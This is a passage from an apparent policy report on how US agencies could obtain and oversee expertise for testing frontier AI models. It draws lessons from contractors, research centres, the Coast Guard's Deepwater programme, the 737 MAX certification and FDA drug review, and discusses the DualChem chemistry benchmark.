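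Government-wide evidence is more limited. GAO reviewed how selected agencies used IPA assignments in fiscal years 2016 to 2020 and found that OPM did not have complete and accurate data on the programme's use. Without a reliable count, it is hard to tell whether borrowed specialists improve an agency's decisions, or even how many return for a second assignment. The Tech Force has no retention record yet because its first members will not finish their terms until 2028.

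The strongest argument for short terms is that knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly. Someone on a two-year term would arrive with recent experience and probably see several generations of models before leaving, which is enough to learn how tests fail.

Agencies also lose knowledge when specialists leave, though they can reduce the loss. Test software, records of past runs and notes on why the team rejected a design can all stay behind if the agency gives people time to write them up. Informal knowledge is usually lost, such as knowing that one developer's reports tend to omit failed attempts, or that a certain score jumped because the tools changed. A permanent core of even three or four people could retain much of that knowledge and keep the standard tests the same from year to year. LawAI suggests letting successful Tech Force members apply for permanent posts without competing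 against the public again. This would cost almost nothing, but it would not narrow the pay gap.

A more difficult problem is that the prospect of a later job may influence specialists' judgment. Research on other agencies gives mixed results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers and found tougher enforcement by those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC, but some signs of weaker enforcement by those in this group who were based in Washington.

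One plausible reason for the difference is that some of this work is more visible to outsiders. Law firms can watch an SEC lawyer win a hard case in court, and they want to hire people with that skill. A patent examiner mostly works alone on thousands of files that few people read closely. An AI tester who publishes a serious flaw in a model demonstrates skill to every developer, including the model's own. If the results stay inside government or go only to the developer, the tester's position is closer to the examiner's, and a future employer may be the only reader who remembers whether the report was harsh.

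## Contractors and government-sponsored research centres

Engineers who will not take a federal salary, even for two years, may still do government work through a company or research centre, which can hold the contract and pay them more than an agency could. An agency with a contract already in place can get a study started in weeks, but it then has to judge work it might not have been able to do itself.

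### Four kinds of supplier

| Supplier | How the agency orders work | Who may see companies' secrets | Who signs the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that provides support staff, who sit in government offices | Usually a task order under an existing contract, often billed by the hour | The staff, if they sign nondisclosure agreements and the owner's terms allow it | The official they work for; their names may not appear |
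| Firm that sells a particular test or study | A contract that describes the product and sets a price and a date | The firm's team, for whatever the agency or the developer agrees to share | The firm signs its report, and an official signs any decision |
| FFRDC | A task under the centre's long-term agreement with its sponsor, without a new competition | The centre's staff, who have wider access than ordinary contractors | The centre signs its findings, and the sponsor decides |
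| National laboratory | A task from the Energy Department; other agencies pay through that department | Laboratory staff, on much the same terms as at an FFRDC | The laboratory signs its findings, and the agency that paid decides |

The last two rows overlap. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and companies, universities or non-profits run 16 of them as FFRDCs. Unlike most other centres, these laboratories have equipment that would be very expensive to duplicate. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending hostile commands to the circuit breakers that connected it to the grid. An agency would have few better places to find out whether an AI model could help someone carry out a similar attack.

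A contractor generally gets no more information from a developer than the government does. A developer that voluntarily gives test results to an agency can insist that no contractor read them.

The influence of support contractors is the hardest to trace. For example, a contractor's analyst might read a developer's 200-page safety report and write a two-page summary for an official, who edits it lightly and sends it on. The analyst chose which caveats to keep, but nobody further up knows that an analyst was involved.

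### What the government may not hand over

A 1998 law defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Contractors may collect facts, run tests and recommend action, but they may not set policy, command federal employees or decide how to spend public money. A firm could therefore report how far a model got in a simulated attack, but an official would have to decide how to respond.

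That division means little if the official can't judge the report's quality. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy told agencies to keep enough skilled employees to stay in control of their most important work, even where contractors do most of it.

The other limit is the organisational conflict of interest, which concerns the firm more than its individual staff. GAO and the courts have sorted these conflicts into three types, which in AI testing might look like this:

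- A firm reads a developer's unpublished results on one contract and uses them to win another (unequal access to information).
- A firm writes the specification for a government test and then bids to run it (biased ground rules).
- A firm scores a model built by one of its own customers or owners (impaired objectivity).

The official who awards the contract must check for conflicts of interest beforehand. The usual remedies are to separate the teams, bar the firm from later work or choose another firm. The agency can also waive the rule.

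In April 2025 Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook. Agencies already use the new text through "class deviations", formal permissions to depart from the published regulation, while the permanent rules go through the normal process, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). In June 2026 OMB announced the first proposed rules and promised two more packages (OMB, 2026).

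The FAR overhaul has not settled the rules on organisational conflicts of interest. Congress asked for clearer rules in 2022, and a January 2025 proposal would have defined the three types of conflict. The overhaul did not adopt that proposal, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, and regulators have left the matter to a separate rulemaking, according to another law firm, Schwabe. Officials deciding whether an AI tester has a conflict therefore still have to rely largely on past disputes.

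Contractor staff face lighter rules than part-time advisers. Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, does not apply to these staff. Schwabe reports that the rewritten FAR requires contractors to obtain nondisclosure agreements from certain employees and to prevent those employees from using non-public information for personal gain. But those provisions were written for purchasing support, so a contractor's employee who tests AI models while owning shares in a developer might not be covered unless the contract adds its own terms.

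### The FFRDC bargain

FFRDCs give the government outside expertise with fewer of these conflicts. The sponsoring agency commits for up to five years at a time and can renew after a review. The centre gets unusual access to the government's staff, facilities and data, including other suppliers' confidential data. In return, it must act in the public interest, disclose its affairs to the sponsor and not use its position to compete with private companies. Developers therefore have less to fear from showing it their results, because it will not sell a rival product.

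Several centres have tested software or defended networks for decades. Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute, which set up the first national computer emergency response team in 1988. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* puts the institute's staff at about 700 and its annual budget at about $130 million, or 13 times what CAISI receives. MITRE, a non-profit, operates a cybersecurity centre for NIST and a larger engineering centre for the Pentagon. It also maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, and the Institute for Defense Analyses runs a centre that specialises in codes and computing.

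The federation, a research and advocacy group, thinks none of these centres meets the Commerce Department's needs. The Software Engineering Institute's AI work is mostly for defence, and MITRE's centre at NIST works more on security than on testing models. The federation wants Commerce to sponsor a new AI centre, which could start with a few dozen researchers and support staff for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay more than an agency, though probably much less than AI companies.

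Two constraints limit how much this would help. Setting up a centre has recently taken 12 to 18 months from the first public notice, far longer than the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days. An agency must also show that it has enough expertise to evaluate a centre's work before creating one, so it is not supposed to use an FFRDC as a substitute for having its own specialists.

The federation mentions concerns that agencies renew agreements with existing centres without seriously considering alternatives, and that centres drift beyond their original missions. At the Energy Department, by contrast, tighter oversight of the laboratories led to worries about micromanagement. A panel convened for the Institute for Defense Analyses advised sponsors to set the goals and leave the methods to the laboratory. The advice is sensible, but the institute runs centres itself and so has an interest in it.

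### Deepwater: a buyer that could not check

The Coast Guard's Deepwater programme is the standard American example of a buyer that gave its contractor too much control. The programme, the largest purchase in the service's history, was meant to modernise or replace 15 classes of ships, aircraft and other equipment. In June 2002 the service hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to run it, partly because the service lacked the expertise to manage something so large, according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2008). The service described what it wanted in broad terms, such as the ability to intercept illegal immigrants, and the contractor worked out what equipment to buy or build. Officials told GAO that they had bought the proposal as a package and could not reject any single part.

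The contractor could also certify that its own work met the required standards. Buyers and regulators often accept this, including in aviation, but someone still has to review the certificates.

The early work included lengthening 110-foot patrol boats to 123 feet for use until new ones arrived. The plan covered 49 boats, but only eight were converted. In February 2006, someone who had spent two and a half years trying to make the contractor follow the contract complained to a government hotline. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) upheld two of the complaint's four allegations.

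The Coast Guard's contract required low-smoke cables because the older kind gives off toxic fumes in a fire, but about 85 cables on each boat did not comply. The contractor asked for an exception in May 2004 and got it in December. By then it had installed the cables on at least four boats and wrongly certified that they met the requirement. The Coast Guard granted the exception without finding out how flammable or toxic the cables were.

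The other involved electronics mounted outside, exposed to salt water and storms. Thirty components on each boat did not meet the contract's environmental requirements. The certificate for one boat, the *Matagorda*, stated that no weather requirements applied, although it cited a military standard that sets them. The Coast Guard learned of the problem in July 2005, after accepting seven of the eight boats. The inspector general concluded that the service would have caught it if it had reviewed the certificates.

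The contractor was not at fault in the two remaining complaints, but one of them shows a different weakness. The contract asked for a video surveillance system without stating how many cameras it should have or what they should cover. The contractor installed four cameras, which met the contract but left gaps in coverage. A specialist could have noticed the omission before anyone signed.

The hulls failed for an unrelated reason. The *Matagorda*'s hull buckled at sea in September 2004, and on 30 November 2006 the Coast Guard withdrew all eight boats because their hulls kept deforming and some had been breached. The government alleged in a lawsuit that Bollinger Shipyards, the subcontractor that lengthened the boats, had submitted calculations that put the hulls' strength at twice the true figure. It also alleged that Bollinger had run the calculation three times and sent only the highest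 and least accurate result, according to the Justice Department's *Bollinger Shipyards Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Suit*. Bollinger settled for $8.5 million without admitting liability, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

The Coast Guard had paid about $78 million for the work, according to Insurance Journal (2015), which drew on the lawsuit. Washington Technology's *IG* (2009) puts the cost of the boats at $87 million. By either figure, the settlement recovered only about a tenth of the money. The service also lost eight boats that had been on patrol before the conversion.

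The Coast Guard had other problems besides a shortage of engineers. In 2004 its chief engineer warned in a memo about structural flaws in another Deepwater ship, the much larger National Security Cutter, but construction went ahead. GAO warned the same year that the Coast Guard took a "hands-off approach" when the two main subcontractors decided whether to build things themselves or buy them from others.

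In April 2007 the commandant announced that the Coast Guard would take over the lead role, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on contractors to do the government's work. Its own project managers took back jobs such as drafting work orders. According to Washington Technology's *GAO* (2007), the service confirmed its chief engineer as the technical authority for purchases and planned to use outside reviewers such as the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets standards for ship design. It also began to track costs for each type of ship or aircraft instead of for the whole programme, where only a catastrophe would have triggered a warning.

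In 2008 almost 20 per cent of the posts in the Coast Guard's purchasing workforce were vacant, and support contractors did key jobs such as estimating costs. According to GAO, the service asked for money for 100 more posts the next year, while its use of support contractors was still growing.

Later programmes had mixed results. Bollinger won the contract for the Fast Response Cutters that are replacing the old patrol boats, and dozens are in service. Closer supervision probably helped, but so did starting from a proven Dutch design. The larger Offshore Patrol Cutter has run far over budget and behind schedule. The government cancelled two of the ships in July 2025, and none was in service by January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coast Guard Cutter Procurement*.

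### Launch reviews at the Aerospace Corporation

Someone who recalculated the hull strength independently would have had a good chance of catching a figure twice the true one. The Aerospace Corporation, an FFRDC that works mainly for the Space Force, does that kind of checking for military rocket launches. Its engineers follow a rocket from the factory to the launch pad, examine test data, and use their own models to calculate its trajectory and the forces on it. They then state in writing whether it is ready to fly, and a government official decides whether to launch.

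In the 1990s the Air Force cut back its oversight of military launches to save money. Three Titan IV missions in a row failed between August 1998 and April 1999. Before the third, an engineer had typed −0.199 instead of −1.992 in the guidance software, and the rocket left a military communications satellite worth about $800 million in a useless orbit. A contractor had independently verified the software but missed the error because it tested with default values.

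A review panel called for stronger checks, and the Air Force gave Aerospace a larger role again. Over the next two decades the Atlas V and Delta IV rockets carried most of the military's large satellites without losing one to a launch failure, although a leaking valve on a 2007 flight left a pair of intelligence satellites in a lower orbit than planned. No one can tell from the record how much of this was due to Aerospace, because the rockets were newer designs and their manufacturers had also become more careful.

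### DualChem

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale and CAISSI work under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory and a company share staff, data and facilities. The laboratory may not pay the company, and the FAR's conflict-of-interest rules do not apply because the government isn't buying anything.

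DualChem consists of questions that an honest chemist might ask but whose answers could also help someone make something dangerous, whereas earlier chemistry tests mostly contain openly harmful requests. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. CAISSI chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models. By Scale's figures, the models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when models identified a possible danger, they usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

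An official would probably want to know whether 67 per cent is dangerous, but the score alone doesn't show that. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a test should establish what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has, and which obstacle it removes. Measuring that directly would mean giving chemistry tasks to novices, some with the model and some without. DualChem's reported results usefully show the models' knowledge and when the models withhold it, but they don't measure how much the models would help an attacker.

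The official would also need to know how Scale counted refusals. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a cautious model that knows a lot of chemistry would score low, but it would score much higher once someone got past its safeguards. With 600 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the gap between 50 and 67 is real, but a gap of two points between leading models may not be.

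Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that researchers can no longer learn much about new models from many biology benchmark tasks, because recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks. Scale keeps DualChem's data private so that developers can't train on it, which should keep the benchmark useful for longer. However, this also prevents outside chemists from checking the quality of the questions, so CAISSI has to be able to check them itself.

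Scale also has a financial tie to Meta, an AI developer. In June 2025, four months after Scale announced the partnership, Meta bought a 49 per cent non-voting stake in the company and hired its chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. Under an ordinary contract, an official would have had to consider whether these ties impaired Scale's objectivity in scoring Meta's models. Nothing reported about DualChem suggests bias, and CAISI's part in the work offers some protection against it.

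When the partnership began, Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing capacity, which would be slow and expensive and probably couldn't keep up with demand. Scale has a commercial interest in this argument, but CAISSI's small budget supports it. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must still analyse the results and make the policy decisions, so it needs people with the skills to do the analysis.

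### Research centres as checkers of classified tests

The government has a harder job with its classified tests of AI hacking ability, which Executive Order 14409 set up in June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that experts outside the process cannot catch mistakes.

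Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint FFRDCs as assessors, and suggests MITRE's engineering centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the Pentagon, and they don't depend on developers for money. Elsewhere in AI, safety claims rest on the companies' own tests or on testers that the companies choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Under Liu's plan, federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu considers the delay from the extra step manageable.

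The centres are much less independent of the government than of the developers, and the work that needs checking here is the government's own. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office, run by Emil Michael, sponsors the other three. A centre that found a serious flaw in the NSA's benchmark would have to report it to its own sponsor or to a sister agency. The Aerospace Corporation also checks work that its sponsor cares about, but a rocket failure is obvious to everyone, while a badly chosen classified test might go unnoticed for years. An Energy Department laboratory might be a better checker because its sponsor has less stake in the result.

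### What the buyer has to know

A government office can judge a supplier's work without matching the supplier's expertise. The Deepwater boats suggest that it does need someone who can write a requirement precisely enough that a poor product fails it, someone who will read the certificates, and the right to see every run of a test. An AI tester who tries five set-ups and reports only one could mislead a buyer as badly as the alleged choice among three hull calculations.

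Checking a sample takes less work than repeating the whole test. Suppose a vendor has scored 1 in 20 of a model's answers wrongly. A specialist who rescores 60 answers chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. A few days' work would then be enough to show that the buyer should look further. But rescoring would not show whether the vendor had asked the right questions. Judging that takes someone who knows the subject and has built tests before.

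Agencies without their own technical evaluators can borrow them from other agencies. In March 2026 GSA arranged for CAISSI to help it choose and interpret benchmarks for AI models before agencies use them, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. GSA had also drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to run its own evaluations of the AI systems it buys. The Super Intelligence Force could similarly order a study under another agency's contract and have one of CAISSI's testers write the requirements and read the raw results. The tester would be most useful before the agency signs, because a vendor that meets a badly written requirement is still entitled to payment.

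## Two regulators compared: company engineers in aviation, in-house reviewers for drugs

A government short of specialists can also rely on the engineers who designed the product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner before it carries passengers, and it authorises Boeing's own staff to do most of the checking. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead employs thousands of people to review drug companies' data. Both agencies can legally refuse approval, so the main difference is who does the technical work.

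### How Boeing's employees certify for the FAA

Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, who each dealt regularly with an agency contact. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it approves the company instead. An experienced manufacturer then chooses and manages its own authorised engineers, with little involvement from the FAA.

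To get a new airliner approved, a manufacturer such as Boeing writes certification plans explaining how it will prove that each part meets the regulations. The FAA decides which findings to keep for its own engineers and which to delegate. The company's designers then run the tests and write up the analysis. If the FAA has delegated a finding, an authorised company employee decides on the agency's behalf whether the evidence meets the rule. The FAA is supposed to review this work according to risk before it issues the certificate, and to keep novel or safety-critical designs for itself.

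In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

Regulators have good reason to delegate work to the engineers who designed an aircraft, since nobody knows it better, and most aviation authorities do so. A team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reviewed Boeing's case and concluded in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that, with adequate oversight, extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety".

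The weakness is that authorised engineers depend on Boeing for their salary, benefits and supervision. They also had limited contact with the FAA. An engineer with a concern first had to try to resolve it inside Boeing. Boeing's procedures allowed engineers to contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and they then had to send Boeing's ODA unit a summary of the conversation.

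### The software on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots lost control, and all 346 people on the two flights died.

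The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing then let MCAS activate at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing employees had noticed several of the dangers, according to the House committee. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. In December 2015 an authorised engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead the system. The following year another asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed that concern, found no breach of a requirement and made minor adjustments.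 Neither this concern nor the simulator result reached the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to report the simulator result.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound unremarkable, because airlines would save money if pilots of the older 737 did not need simulator training for the new one. At a meeting in 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorised engineer approved the plan. Boeing later told the committee that the team had decided to keep the MCAS name. The meeting record supports Boeing's claim that the team would keep using the name internally, but it also supports the committee's account of what Boeing would tell outsiders.

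Boeing's safety calculation also needed critical review. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope at the time. This allowed a failure as likely as one in 10,000 to pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought the one-in-1,000 factor was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

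### What the FAA's engineers knew

The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing over time. In 2013 Boeing had 28 of the 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had 79 of 91. The House committee took these figures from a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, DOT OIG (2020). The FAA at first kept the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the final approval to Boeing. A month later it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

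The documents the FAA received would not have shown its engineers how MCAS worked. The joint review team found the description scattered among revised papers from the previous 737. Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the safety papers, to describe the low-speed version. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. FAA staff and Boeing wrote 88 "issue papers" on unusual features of the MAX, but none on MCAS.

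On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. The same day, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot had known about it.

FAA certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, according to Insurance Journal, and some of them first learned then how the whole system worked. The joint review team believed that earlier FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That seems likely, because an experienced engineer would question using a flight-control surface in a new way, although it can't be tested.

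Boeing disputes part of this account. It says it told the FAA several times that MCAS would operate at low speed, and that FAA staff saw MCAS do so during flight tests. The FAA's draft review, written after the first crash, found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no breach of the regulations. If the review is right, the failure is more worrying, because a company could follow the procedure and still leave the regulator without the facts it needed.

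### The regulator's staff

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people for about 1,500 authorised Boeing staff, or one for every 33. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The joint review team counted two technical staff for each Boeing airliner programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. Two years later the office still had only 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers (Gates 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*).

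These engineers had to approve the items the FAA had kept while also auditing Boeing's work on everything else. The inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA had no reliable way to decide how many people this oversight needed. Many of the problems FAA inspectors found were paperwork errors.

More engineers at the regulator would have helped only if Boeing's staff had told them what to examine. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised staff who responded reported possible "undue pressure", and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it. The joint review team also found signs of such pressure.

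The FAA's engineers also had trouble with their own managers. The House committee describes managers siding with Boeing against technical staff over the rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. MITRE surveyed the FAA's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, and one respondent compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons", though 69 per cent of respondents were comfortable reporting safety concerns. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been keener to answer, so the survey probably overstates how common such complaints were.

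### Changes since the crashes

For the redesigned MCAS, the FAA set up what it called an independent team of aircraft-safety, systems and flight-test experts, whose work appears in the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The agency also did more of the approval work itself. Even so, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

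Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and the FAA must approve the engineers a company chooses to act on the agency's behalf. The agency may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The rules on disclosure and pilot response address two of the main failures with MCAS.

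It also allows larger fines for pressuring authorised staff, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had just agreed to pay $1.21 million, a small sum for a company of its size, to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure.

In February 2021 DOT OIG concluded that Boeing's unit still did not ensure that authorised staff were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of its recommendations, and two were still open in June 2026. One of these is to update the rule on changed products, which let Boeing certify the MAX as a version of a 1960s aircraft without a full assessment of how its new and old systems worked together.

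An expert panel required by the 2020 law made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The panel thought that Boeing's reorganised unit left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

Factory problems have been harder to fix. A panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in January 2024 because Boeing's workers had not replaced the bolts that held it, a production fault that better design reviews would not have caught. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and fixing such faults were not effective. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless began letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates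 for individual MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks.

### How the FDA reviews a drug

The FDA becomes involved long before a company asks to sell a drug. The company must submit its plan for testing the drug on people before the tests start, and the agency has 30 days to object. The plan normally sets out which patients will take part, what the company will measure and how it will analyse the results. The FDA's staff can later compare the plan with what the company did.

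After the trials, the company submits each patient's results and its own conclusions. An FDA team that includes doctors, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists then reviews the application. The statisticians try to reproduce the main result from the raw data and test whether it holds under different assumptions, for example about patients who dropped out. The doctors read individual cases to check whether the company counted side effects properly, and inspectors visit some of the hospitals that ran the trials. If the FDA approves the drug, it publishes much of the review, including disagreements among its staff.

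Antidepressant trials are an example of how much difference this makes. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and all but one of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Researchers and companies published only three of those as such, left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought nearly every trial had succeeded, while the FDA's reviewers had judged only about half positive.

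The industry pays for much of this work. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay annual fees for products on the market and a fee with each major application, about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. These fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. It aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months for priority drugs.

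The FDA can also compete for specialists better than most agencies. Since 2016 it has been able to pay some scientists up to the president's salary of $400,000, about twice the top of the pay range for testers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

### Staff numbers, deadlines and departures

After the fees began, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 GAO report. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues investigated why. They compared approval times with the number of FDA staff over several decades, which let them separate the effect of more reviewers from the effect of industry funding. They found that more staff led to faster approvals, and they detected no difference between staff paid from fees and staff paid from taxes.

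This suggests that Congress could have bought the same speed with public money. The study is weaker evidence about independence, because it measured how quickly the FDA decided, not how well. Other things changed in the 1990s, including the agency's computers and the pressure from AIDS patients for faster access, and a study of this kind can't fully separate their effects from those of staffing.

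The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA officials disputed some of the data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by their main finding. Reviewers may have hurried, or difficult drugs may have taken until the deadline. The researchers tried to account for the second possibility by comparing similar drugs.

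Reviewers can also end up working for the companies they reviewed. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood-disease drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010 (*Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers*, BMJ, 2016). Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. Those 15 were about a quarter of the whole group, most of whom stayed at the agency for years.

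The study did not test whether the prospect of an industry job affected reviewers' decisions. Few employers outside the FDA and industry need cancer doctors who can judge a trial, so many reviewers would probably have moved to industry even if they had been strict. Prasad himself joined the FDA in 2025 as head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products.

In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began cutting about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, a little under a fifth of the total. It said the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors. But reviewers depend on staff who arrange inspections, manage applications and write policy. The department removed many of those staff, then asked some to come back. Several senior officials also left, including the head of the office that reviews new drugs.

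The effect of the cuts on reviews is hard to measure so far. The FDA missed some of its target dates in 2025, but its main drug centre approved 46 new drugs, compared with 50 the year before and 37 in 2022. Most of the applications for those 46 drugs had arrived before the cuts, and the number of approvals does not show whether tired reviewers checked less. On Carpenter's evidence, a lasting fall in staff should eventually slow approvals. If managers insist on the old deadlines, it might reduce the quality of reviews instead.

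### How the two systems compare

The FDA's reviewers are more independent of any one company than the Boeing engineers who check Boeing's aircraft, although neither system is free of industry influence. Drug companies pay into a common fund and cannot cut the salary of a reviewer who rejects their drug, whereas Boeing sets its engineers' pay. The FDA also bars most of its reviewers from owning shares in drug companies.

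Employing independent reviewers does not guarantee that managers will listen to them. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although its own statisticians thought the evidence too weak and its outside advisers had voted against it. FAA engineers also complained that their managers did not listen to them. The FDA publishes its reviews, so outsiders could read the statisticians' objections, while the FAA's disputes mostly came out through whistleblowers and congressional investigators.

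It is hard to say which system is faster, because the two reviews start at different stages of development. Boeing applied for the MAX's certificate in June 2012 and received it almost five years later, but it was still designing the aircraft for much of that time. A drug company has usually finished its trials when the FDA's deadline starts to run. Delegation probably saves time, since the FAA would need many more engineers to make every finding itself. Some of the time saved on the MAX was lost when the FAA grounded it for 20 months.

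The choice between the two systems depends less on money than it first appears to. Under delegation, Boeing pays its 1,500 authorised staff directly, and taxpayers fund only the few dozen people who oversee them. But drug companies also pay most of the cost of their own regulation, and Congress could charge aircraft manufacturers a similar fee to hire FAA engineers.

Boeing's engineers noticed the MAX system's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activations years before the crashes, probably because they worked with the system every day. Their concerns did not reach anyone with both the authority and the motive to stop the design. The case gives some reason to doubt that outsiders are better at finding what a company has missed.

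The FDA's reviewers are good at finding weak analysis and unfavourable results that a company has played down, but they can find only what is in the data. If a side effect harms one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has about a 74 per cent chance of including no cases.

### What carries over to AI testing

Evaluators of frontier AI could review test plans early, as the FDA does, even though nobody has settled how to test these models. Before testing, a developer could file its questions, the tools it will give the model, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Evaluators could then see if the company dropped a test or moved the pass mark after a bad result. This needs staff who can read a plan critically, but far fewer than running every test would.

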